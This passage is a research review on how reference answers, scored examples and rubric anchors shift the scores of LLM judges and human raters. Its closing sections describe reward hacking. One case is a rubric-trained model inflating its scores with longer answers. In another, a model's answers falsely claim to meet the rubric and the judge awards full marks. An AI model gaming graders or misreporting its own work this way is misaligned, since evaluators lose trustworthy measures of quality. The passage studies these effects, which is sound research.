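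The score changes under the mildest variant include any noise, so they give a rough upper limit on it. Roman numerals changed about 16% of GPT-4o's scores, so the reference must account for most of the 46%. For Qwen3 8B, the share of scores changed by the reference was only 6 to 12 percentage points higher than the share changed by the mildest variant.

### Why the largest disturbance improved the scores

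The reference marked 5 also gave some of the best correlations with people's scores in both collections. Li and colleagues report that with such a reference in the prompt and a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o's Spearman correlations were 0.605 on BiGGen Bench and 0.634 on FLASK, compared with 0.567 and 0.553 for the baseline. The voting may have contributed to the gain.

A scored reference can change many scores and still improve the ranking because the baseline scores were flawed. Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, and Mistral Small gave more 4s than people did. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and also found that scores bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. A judge that sees an example of a 5 has a reason to lower the score of a merely decent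 response, and this separates responses that used to tie. The reference may also contain facts that the judge needs to check the response.

With references marked 1 to 4, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores close to the reference's. This assimilation looks like numeric anchoring, but the reference's text changed along with its number. A judge could also give a response a 3 by following the instructions, if it compared the response with a mediocre sample marked 3 and found them similar.

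The references also came from different sources. Those marked 5 came with the two collections, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced the others, one writing text to fit the description of each score and the other checking it. The judges may have treated model-written flaws differently from the flaws in real responses. A cleaner test would show the same text marked 3 to some judges and 5 to others, much as the chatbot experiment needed a human reply worth 50 as well as one worth 100. Without that test, it remains possible that a reference marked 5 also pulls scores upward, which might be hard to see because the judges were already generous.

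Li and colleagues recommend a reference answer with full marks, and their results support this for ranking responses. But given the flip rate, an acceptance threshold chosen under the old prompt will let through a different set of responses under the new one.

### One right answer or many

Whether a reference answer helps a judge depends on how many other answers would be equally good. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge looking for errors in news summaries scored 0.552 when it saw a reference summary instead of the article, no better than the 0.565 of a judge that saw neither. The reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors, because an accurate summary can include facts that the reference leaves out.

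The result reversed on 500 pairs of answers to questions with one correct answer each. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on wrong ones, was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant background text and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. The reference answer helped more partly because a correct answer repeats it.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested six LLM judges on checking the values that an AI system fills in when it calls a software tool. Adding a reference value improved the overall accuracy of all six, but it could also make them reject a different value that was equally correct. Human raters had the same problem with translations when their only reference chose one of several possible readings.

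Judges do not always follow the reference, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade against them. Many judges followed their own knowledge, and changes to the prompt did not fix this. A judge that ignores a false reference may be more truthful, but it is not doing the task, and its scores are hard to interpret when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. Li and colleagues' judges may have followed the reference because their own knowledge did not clearly settle whether a response was a 3 or a 4.

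### Scored examples from other questions

A calibration example can also come from a different question, as in the financial-advice incident. It can then show the judge only how strict to be, not what the right answer is.

Lail and Markham tested this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one best response and three worse ones. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10 in a separate call. Its judgment counted as correct only if the best response scored higher than all three others. The extra example was a response to another question, with the score the same model had given it.

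| Example shown | One call | Average of eight calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| A good response to a different kind of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The gains with one call were small, from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and the margin of error on each figure is about 2 points. The gains disappeared with eight calls. One sentence about what mattered for the type of question, such as whether the mathematical reasoning was valid, helped more and still added 2.1 points with eight calls.

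This is the newest judge in any of these tests, and its results suggest that one scored example does little for ranking. The example may still have shifted the scores. All four responses to a question were judged with the same example, so a one-point shift in every score would not have changed the winner. Lail and Markham do not report average scores, which an evaluator would need to work out how the example affects which responses pass a threshold.

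Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured the absolute level and found a large shift. They had Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters accept or reject answers to questions about videos after seeing four examples with verdicts. They used the same 200 answers from each of two collections throughout and changed only the examples. People accepted 56.5% of the answers in the first collection and 63.5% in the second.

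| Verdicts in the four examples | Accepted, first collection | Accepted, second collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Mostly positive examples raised acceptance by 20 to 30 points, but mostly negative ones did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward "yes" and the positive examples strengthened that tendency. But with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, which gives their explanation little support. They also tested only one set of mostly positive examples, and its mix of question types differed from that of the other sets. A judge that gives a number might behave differently from one that answers yes or no.

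The acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to the judge's quality. After mostly negative examples, the judge's acceptance rate in the first collection was within 1.5 points of people's, but only because the 33 answers it wrongly accepted nearly offset the 30 it wrongly rejected.

An evaluator with a few human-scored items can put them in the judge's prompt as examples or use them to rescale its scores afterwards. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the two approaches. With fewer than about 40 items, rescaling gave no reliable improvement, and using the same items as examples worked better. This is a good reason to include scored examples, provided that they don't all have the same score.

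### The order and symbols of the rubric

Rearranging the rubric changed many of the scores in Li and colleagues' experiment, but it hardly changed how well they agreed with people's scores. The Spearman correlation between the two changed by less than 0.03 in 37 of 40 comparisons. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as a rubric that starts at 5 or uses letters. The evidence for that advice is weak, because the differences are small and help one judge but hurt another. As with shifted score ranges, the best format depends on the model.

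Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, offer an explanation for the effect of order. A judge that reads a list of five described scores is answering a multiple-choice question, and language models often prefer options in certain positions. The researchers gave six judges each rubric in ten orders, with every score appearing twice in every position, so a judge with no such preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

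Averaging the scores from the ten orders brought the judges' scores closer to people's than a single fixed order did in 8 of 12 comparisons. Random orders worked about as well, and averaging three of them gave roughly two thirds of the gain. Li and colleagues advise against random order, but they tested single prompts, where the position preference remains, not averages over several.

Xu and colleagues also report that averaging over orders changed the top-ranked response for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since a fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores, while an average over ten orders has decimals.

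A further test added worked reference points for both ends of the scale. The position preference fell to about two thirds of its original strength, while an instruction to ignore the order had almost no effect. Fixed reference points can therefore weaken an arbitrary influence, but this one remained statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and collection. The test measured only the preference for positions, so the reference points could have introduced a bias of their own that it did not detect.

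### Anchoring inside a language model

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for the source of anchoring within the model, using estimates rather than ratings. In 60 questions, the model first judged whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number and then estimated it. Another 40 questions were preceded by an irrelevant number, such as the number of socks in a drawer.

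They measured the first kind with the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate after the high number − median estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number)

One question asked how much water the world's avocado farms use each year, with 3.65 and 10.85 billion cubic metres as the two anchors. If the median estimates were 5.0 and 7.9, the index would be 2.9 / 7.2, or about 0.4. An index of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the median estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Huang and colleagues cite 0.4 to 0.6 as typical for people. The last two columns below give the share of questions with a clear effect.

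| Model | Anchoring index | Number considered first | Irrelevant number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Numbers that the model had to consider affected its estimates more than irrelevant ones did, as they do for people. The test for irrelevant numbers counts any change in the estimate as anchoring, even a change away from the anchor, so it probably overstates how often anchoring occurred.

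Huang and colleagues traced ten questions through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, to find where the effect arises. They saved the model's internal states for each word at each layer during a normal run. They then ran it again with noise added to important words and put the saved states back one at a time. A state mattered if restoring it brought back much of the original answer. The anchor number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle, so they call the effect shallow.

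The method supports a narrower conclusion, because later words can read information from the anchor in the early layers and carry it forward. Restoring the anchor's own state in a late layer would then have no effect, even though the anchor would still influence the model through those words. Ten questions and one small model are also weak evidence for a general account.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce anchoring. Telling Llama to think carefully had no such effect. Asking Llama to set its own criteria before answering reduced the overall share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%, but the same prompt did not help a Qwen model (40.0% before, 40.8% after). Kapetanovic and colleagues found that step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 follow an earlier score more closely.

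*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Owusu and Feldman that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This would fit judges that override a false reference answer but copy the score of a mediocre sample. None of these studies traced the effect of a scored reference through a judge, so the link is a guess.

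### What doesn't carry over to people

An LLM judge that scores one response per call processes the reference again for every response. A person usually reads it once, relies on memory for the rest of the batch, and also compares each response with earlier ones. The reference's influence on a person's scores could fade during the batch or become mixed with the effects of those comparisons.

Averaging eight calls to one model does not remove its bias toward the last position, because all the calls share that bias. A panel of eight people is less likely to have a bias in common. The position biases of particular models, and the layers in which an anchor acts, are not evidence about human raters.

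Li and colleagues could compute a flip rate because the same LLM judge can score a response with and without the reference, and neither score affects the other. Human raters may remember their first score and can't forget a reference they have read. Researchers therefore have to compare different groups of raters, and differences in leniency between the groups affect the result. Li and colleagues' correlations show only that a reference brought models' scores closer to existing human scores. Research on training human raters addresses whether scored examples improve the human scores themselves.

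## Rubric anchors and calibration examples for human raters

Exam boards and employers gave raters fixed reference points long before anyone rated AI outputs, so that a score would depend on the work and not on who judged it or when. In the rating model, this means reducing the variance of leniency and perhaps some of the noise. Research on these methods includes clear successes, but also cases in which the reference points biased the scores.

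### Sample essays for exam markers

In a large essay exam, senior examiners usually choose some of the candidates' essays, agree on a score for each, and use them to train the other markers. These benchmark scripts are calibration examples. They directly address differences in leniency, because a marker who scores them a point too low can see the gap and correct it.

Anchor examples do less to reduce the effect of reading order. Markers tend to score an essay lower after good essays than after poor ones, a contrast effect that Scholer and colleagues later found with search results. In *The Use of Model Essays to Reduce Context Effects in Essay Scoring* (1984), Hughes and Keeling gave markers model essays to refer to, but the effect persisted. Perhaps markers remember the last few essays they read better than the models.

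When an essay gets a second reading, the essays around it and the score it already has can both influence its new score. *The Potential Dual Effect of Context Effects and Score Level Effects* (Paden, 1986) proposes a formula for their joint effect, but the paper is theoretical and does not show how large the effect is in practice.

Examiners can also correct scores afterwards instead of trying to change how markers score. Braun and Wainer (1989), in *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics*, describe such an adjustment for the College Board's Advanced Placement exams, meant to make grades depend less on who read each essay and when. In the simplest version, examiners distribute essays to markers at random and compare the markers' averages. If one marker averages 5.2 and the overall average is 4.6, the examiners subtract 0.6 from that marker's scores. If essay scores have a standard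 deviation of 1.5 and each marker reads 100 essays, chance typically shifts a marker's average by only about 0.15. Examiners can correct for differences between days of marking in the same way.

This adjustment can't correct an error that all markers share, but it can't cause one either, because the markers see only the essays. Benchmark scripts can cause a shared error if all the markers learn the same wrong lesson from them.

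### Anchored scales for job performance

Employers more often use rubric anchors. A behaviourally anchored scale covers one aspect of a job and has short descriptions of actual behaviour next to some of its points. On a scale for how clearly someone lectures, a high point might be labelled "answers a student's question with a new example".

Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, tested whether examples of behavior on a rating scale can mislead raters even when the examples are true. They had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them on scales that contained examples of either good or bad performance. The lecturers had done what the examples described, but the examples did not represent their overall performance. Ratings shifted toward the examples.

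Half of the participants read the scales before watching and half afterwards, and the timing made no significant difference. Murphy and Constans conclude that the examples probably affect what raters recall rather than what they notice, which fits the selective recall account of anchoring. However, if the groups were equal, each combination of scale and timing had about 45 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Whether the examples affect recall or attention, a rater looking for the description that matches the performance can find a match in a single untypical moment.

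The bias from a scale's examples seems to stay within that scale. *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* reports two follow-up studies that manipulated the examples on one scale and measured ratings on others. Neither found that the bias spread to the other scales, which varied in how similar they were to the manipulated one. This is a little surprising, since the crowdworkers in Novikova and colleagues' study gave similar scores to different criteria when rating them together.

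Other research on job ratings gives reason to doubt that any scale can remove most differences between raters. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010) cites two analyses of ratings in which several people, such as a boss and colleagues, judge the same employee. Effects specific to the individual rater made up 72% of the variance in one analysis and an average of 58% across two large samples in the other. These effects also appeared to resist various interventions. But a boss and a colleague see different parts of an employee's work, so some of that variance may reflect what each of them saw rather than error. People who rate an AI output all see the same text or video, so their ratings should be easier to align.

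### Training raters to share a standard

According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), research on job appraisal until about 1980 concentrated on reducing rating errors. Trainers warned raters not to give everyone high scores and not to let a general impression decide every score (the halo effect). But high scores are an error only if the employees don't deserve them. Raters who learn to spread out their scores will look less lenient but may become less accurate. Bernardin and Pence reported this outcome in a 1980 article on rater training, subtitled "Creating New Response Sets and Decreasing Accuracy".

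In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative way to train raters, which became known as frame-of-reference training. The trainer explains each aspect of performance and shows examples of good, average and poor work. Trainees then score practice cases, and the trainer tells them what scores the cases deserve and why. The training combines rubric anchors, calibration examples and feedback.

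Researchers usually measure raters' accuracy against the scores of experts who have studied the same performances closely. They can make the comparison in several ways, which can give different results, as this invented example shows.

| | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Average gap from experts | Correlation with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
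| First rater | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Second rater | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The first rater is a point too generous but ranks the employees correctly. The second gets the average right but the order partly wrong. An employer who wants to promote the best person should prefer the first rater, while one who promotes everyone rated 4 or higher may prefer the second.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) is a meta-analysis that compared four kinds of training and treated halo and leniency separately from accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated it with over four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The size of the gain depended on how accuracy was measured. Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on correlations like those in the last column of the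 table, was one of the two measures that improved most.

This is the best evidence that supplied reference points can do more than make people agree. Leniency doesn't affect how a rater ranks people, so training that only removed differences in leniency would not improve the rankings. The raters must have learned something about what good work looks like, or at least what the experts think it looks like. The experts' scores define accuracy in these studies, and trainees learn the experts' standard before researchers test them against it. If that standard is wrong, better training will make raters repeat its errors more consistently.

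It is also unclear which part of the training helps. *Rater training*, an article in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, criticizes earlier studies for lacking rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. Its experiment separated the training's components and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice, as it may have for the workers who scored three extra reviews in Toker and colleagues' experiments.

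Training can also fail to produce a measurable benefit. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. With fewer than 25 surgeons per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Surgeons may also already share a standard for sutures, which would leave little for training to add.

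### Practice rounds with AI-generated video

Developers who collect human ratings of AI outputs have adopted similar training, and some publish agreement figures for it. For *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 graduate-level annotators to rate generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. The annotators gave each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for physical realism and one for whether it carried out the instruction. Before the real work, they completed four rounds of 100 practice videos. After each round, reviewers compared their scores with the rubric and gave feedback on disagreements.

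| Agreement between pairs of annotators | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Scores within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average gap, in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Most of the improvement came in the last round, so a team that stopped after two rounds would have gained little. Percentages like these do not correct for chance. If the videos in the fourth round were more alike in quality, annotators would have given the same score more often even without training. There was also no untrained comparison group and no independent expert scores, so the table can't show whether the annotators moved toward the right score or only toward the reviewers' reading of the rubric.

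Two other video projects report different patterns in rater agreement. *Analytic Score Optimization for Multi Dimension Video Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that agreement rose substantially between a pilot phase and the final phase, to a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.75 for every criterion. Between the phases, the developers both trained the annotators and refined the guidelines, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 annotators trained on annotated examples and pilot rounds. Their alpha was between 0.83 and 0.92 in the first reported trial and between 0.78 and 0.91 in the second. Each trial had only 30 videos, so the fall may be due to chance.

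*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares untrained and trained raters more directly. Its raters chose the better of two videos instead of giving scores. Five untrained lab recruits worked from a one-line definition of each criterion, while five trained recruits first studied detailed guidance with worked examples. Crowdworkers with a record of reliable work had the same detailed guidance and served as the benchmark. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on the full set of 2,000 pairs of videos for the recruits' agreement with one another and on a pilot set of 200 pairs for the last two columns.

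| Criterion | Recruits with one another, untrained / trained | Recruits with crowdworkers, untrained / trained | Crowdworkers with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video quality | 0.224 / 0.339 | 0.185 / 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 / 0.288 | 0.131 / 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Motion | 0.164 / 0.321 | 0.088 / 0.338 | 0.249 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.145 / 0.236 | 0.069 / 0.327 | 0.366 |
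| Ethics | 0.055 / 0.107 | −0.057 / 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Personal preference | 0.195 / 0.284 | 0.167 / 0.281 | 0.297 |

Trained recruits agreed more than untrained recruits on every criterion, and only the trained recruits' ranking of the video generators matched the crowdworkers' ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training gives lab recruits the quality of professional annotators. But the crowdworkers had studied the same guidance and examples, so both groups could have learned the same convention, and agreement between them isn't an independent test of accuracy.

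The last row of the table gives some reason to suspect this. Raters were supposed to answer the preference question partly from their own taste, yet agreement on it rose by nearly half. The training may have made people watch more carefully, which would help with any question, but it may also have taught them which qualities they were supposed to like.

### When calibrated experts still disagree

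In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models wrote to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer on eight qualities from 1 to 5, using a detailed description of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, discussing the anchors and comparing practice ratings.

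The single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about psychosis, suicide and self-harm. There was no comparison group of psychiatrists without the session, so the session may have helped a little. The models' answers may also have been similar in quality, which lowers an ICC. Neither point explains the results for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly an answer states the model's limitations.

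On that quality, one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and another 2.1, though both had read the same rubric anchors. The stricter one gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. In an interview, this psychiatrist said an answer could earn a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

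Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.203 for this quality and interpret it as structured disagreement worse than chance. A negative alpha can suggest that one rater favoured the answers another disliked, but a constant gap between their scores also produces it. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be far below zero even though neither ranked any answer above another. Most of this disagreement is therefore a difference in standards that the designers could remove by adding a sentence to the rubric saying whether the reminder is necessary.

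Adding that sentence would raise agreement immediately, but it would not make the ratings more accurate in any simple sense, because raters would be applying one psychiatrist's view of what an AI system owes its users. The designers might have good reasons for the choice, and a published rule is easier to criticize than an average of 3.8 and 2.1. Jafari and colleagues would rather keep the separate judgments, because the average reflects nobody's clinical view.

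Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a much larger collection of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether an AI system's medical answer met a written criterion. Two or more physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both real differences between answers and disagreement about the same answer.

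The published figures can separate those two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the total variance is 0.181. Two physicians who judge the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and half of that, 0.11, is the variance within a case. That leaves about 0.07 for differences between cases, including differences between criteria, so the ICC is about 0.07/0.18, or 0.39. Differences in leniency have a variance of 0.004, and removing them all would raise the ICC to 0.40.

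Training the physicians to correct for leniency would therefore have been wasted effort here. They already worked from written criteria and had only two options, which may be why so little leniency remained. They disagreed mostly on borderline answers. The odds of disagreement were also 2.55 times higher when the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing information to the test cases might help more than training the physicians, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variance.

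Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), eight trained raters scored documents from an experiment on working with AI, and 61 documents received complete scores from two raters. The ICC was 0.56, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 and weighted kappa was 0.21. A team that sees all three figures and reports only one can make the same training look adequate or poor.

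### How agreement can rise without accuracy

The rating model shows what these agreement figures can miss. Suppose a reference point with a score of a pulls every rating a fraction k of the way toward itself:

new rating = (1 − k) × old rating + k × a

If each rating moves a fraction k of the way toward an example's score a, the mean moves from m to (1 − k) × m + k × a. Each variance is multiplied by (1 − k)², so the ICC doesn't change. With a mean of 3, an example scored 5 and k = 0.2, the mean rises to 3.4. If the variances are 1 for quality, 0.5 for leniency and 0.5 for noise, they shrink to 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32, and the ICC stays at 0.50. But if ratings follow a normal distribution, the share that reach an acceptance threshold of 4 rises from 24% to 30%, ignoring rounding and the ends of the scale.

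Now suppose that the examples teach raters a common level of strictness and cut the differences in leniency by 80%. The standard deviation of leniency falls to a fifth, so its variance falls to a twenty-fifth, from 0.5 to 0.02. The ICC becomes 1/1.52, or 0.66. In this case, the ratings really are more informative.

The same examples could also give raters a shared error that varies from item to item. If every example scored 5 is long, raters may all score long answers too high. If this error has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to quality, it adds to the differences between items and raises the ICC to 1.5/2.02, or 0.74. The third row below has the highest agreement, but quality explains no more of the variance in a single rating than it did without examples.

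| Situation | ICC | Share of variance due to quality, one rating | Share due to quality, average of 10 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Examples reduce leniency differences | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Examples also add a shared error | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The last column is worse still, because averaging ten raters doesn't reduce the shared error. Averaging alone cuts the variance from leniency to 0.05, which leaves little for training to remove. Training helps a single rating if the variance of the shared error is below 0.48, the amount of leniency variance that training removes. For an average of ten ratings, the limit is 0.048. Calibration examples therefore help least, and a bad set does the most harm, when an evaluator averages many ratings per item.

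In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with each other, with no detectable gain in their agreement with human experts. Five judges scored news summaries, and a language model then rewrote the parts of the rubric on which they disagreed most, sometimes adding passing and failing examples. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), while Kendall's tau between the judges and the experts changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021).

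As a control, Han and Kim also had the same model rewrite an equal number of other parts of the rubric, because adding almost any example or context can raise agreement. They cite *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) for this point. Rewriting the disputed parts produced an alpha 0.074 higher than rewriting the others, but agreement with the experts was 0.022 lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. On two other collections of AI outputs, the rewriting had no clear effect on either measure.

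Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before collecting the scores, which makes the result on summaries more credible. The result shows that a team could have seen alpha rise and mistaken that for progress, but not that the clearer rubric did harm. The judges were also models, not people.

### Telling the useful case from the harmful one

The most direct check is to compare the ratings with scores from experts who had no part in choosing the examples. In the model, the correlation between a rating and true quality is the square root of the share of rating variance due to quality. For averages of ten raters, it is 0.95 without examples, 0.98 when the examples only reduce leniency differences, and 0.80 when they add the shared error. Experts also make errors, but if their scores correlate at 0.9 with true quality and their errors are independent of the raters', the correlations between the raters'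 averages and the expert scores are 0.86, 0.88 and 0.72, so the harmful case is still clearly the lowest. Correlation can't detect a shift that moves every rating by the same amount, so the evaluator should also compare the average scores of raters and experts.

This check works only if the experts agree reasonably well. For the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, the result would depend on which psychiatrist the evaluator asked.

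A second check is to write several sets of examples and assign raters to them at random, much as Fomicheva and Specia showed different groups different reference translations. In the third row of the table, two raters who studied the same set have an ICC of 0.74. If each set has its own independent error, two raters who studied different sets have an ICC of 0.50. The difference times the total variance of 2.02 is the variance of the error shared by raters who studied the same set, about 0.5. If the two ICCs are equal, the choice of examples had no such effect. But if one person wrote all the sets and always preferred long answers, every set would have the same error, and only independent experts could reveal it.

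Comparing the average scores of rater groups given different examples shows whether a set of examples raises or lowers scores overall, but this takes many raters. With a leniency variance of 0.5 and five raters per group, two group averages differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.45, even if each rater scores thousands of items. With 50 raters per group, the standard deviation falls to 0.14. An evaluator who can't recruit that many people can have everyone score some of the items before training, then subtract the groups' initial difference from the later one.

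Raters also need a test on new items that differ from the examples. If good answers in both the examples and the test items tend to be long, a rater who has learned to reward length will agree with the experts. The mistake appears only when the test includes excellent short answers and poor long ones. A team that draws its examples and test items from the same few systems will probably miss this mistake, and the raters' accuracy could fall when they rate a system that writes differently.

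## Whether an AI system could use reference points to raise its scores

If calibration examples teach raters to overrate long answers, every system that writes long answers benefits, even though none of them chose the examples. Other reference points come from the system itself, such as a grade it adds to the end of its answer. The table sorts reference points by who sets them.

| Who sets it | Examples | What the rated system can do |
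| --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluator | Numerals on the scale, rubric, calibration examples, reference response | Learn which features the fixed point rewards |
| Chance | Order of the items, other items in the batch | Nothing, as long as the assignment is random |
| The rated system | A grade it gives its own answer, a weaker draft before the final answer, earlier turns of a conversation, a reference or rubric it had to write | Choose the reference point |

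A system sometimes has partial control over the reference points. If it submits five answers at once, it chooses part of the batch. In a revision pipeline, the judge sets the earlier score, but bases it on a draft the system wrote.

A system can exploit the evaluator's reference points without changing them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rubric scores as the reward, then compared the results with the verdicts of three other judges. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge that followed the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. If both figures cover the same prompts, the verdicts conflicted on at least 64% of them. Criteria for whether an answer contains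 something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and the trained model satisfied more of these by writing longer answers with more claims. The judges without the rubric may have had biases too, so the conflict doesn't prove that the answers got worse overall.

### A test for exploitation

A cue is open to exploitation if it raises the score without raising quality, if the rise holds across raters, and if it changes a ranking or a decision. To check the effect on the score, an evaluator can have some raters score an answer with the cue and other raters score the same answer without it:

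shift = average score with the cue − average score without it

When two answers differ only in a cue, their quality can differ only if the cue itself is useful. A statement of confidence such as "I am about 60% sure" helps the reader if it is accurate, so it should earn some credit. It becomes a harmful cue if raters also reward it when it is inaccurate.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model, in which a judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases average bias while average quality stays level or falls. This definition excludes a system that starts using a cue while its answers also improve. The test above includes such a system, because the cue could still put it ahead of a better rival.

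The raters who matter are those whose scores are used to make decisions. If a cue adds 0.3 points with one judge and subtracts 0.3 with another, it does not change their average score, but a developer who trains only with the first judge will still reinforce it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the results varied with the judge. A judge related to the one used in training gave the trained model 17.7 points more than the untrained model for coverage and 8.2 points less on physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another developer, gave it only 5.5 points more for coverage and 28.1 points less on the physicians' criteria.

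Whether a shift changes a decision depends on which systems it affects. Suppose the acceptance threshold for three systems is 4.0 and a cue adds 0.3 points.

| System | No cue | All three use the cue | Only A uses the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.9 (fails) | 4.2 (passes) | 4.2 (passes) |
| B | 4.1 (passes) | 4.4 (passes) | 4.1 (passes) |
| C | 3.6 (fails) | 3.9 (fails) | 3.6 (fails) |

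When all three use the cue, B still ranks first, but A now passes. The evaluator can undo this by raising the threshold to 4.3. When only A uses the cue, it passes and overtakes B. No threshold can correct this, because any threshold high enough to fail A would also fail B. B and C then have a reason to use the cue too, which would restore the ranking but leave every score inflated.

Collecting more ratings makes the cue more likely to determine whether A passes. If single ratings of A have a standard deviation of 1 and A's true average is 3.9, the average of 10 ratings reaches the passing score of 4.0 about 38% of the time without the cue and 74% with it. With 100 ratings, the chances are 16% and 98%, because a larger sample makes A less likely to pass by luck without the cue or fail by bad luck with it.

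### Claims of success inside an answer

The closest published case to a self-assigned grade comes from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compared methods for training small language models on science questions with rubrics. In one method, the small model first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the small model wrote eight answers to each question, an LLM judge marked each rubric criterion as met or not met, and training made the high-scoring answers more likely.

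After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword and phrase search found that 75.2% of the answers claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model wrote an answer that described its own contents, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and ended by declaring that it met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. An answer from a model trained by a different method included actual formulas and scored 0.648 out of 1.

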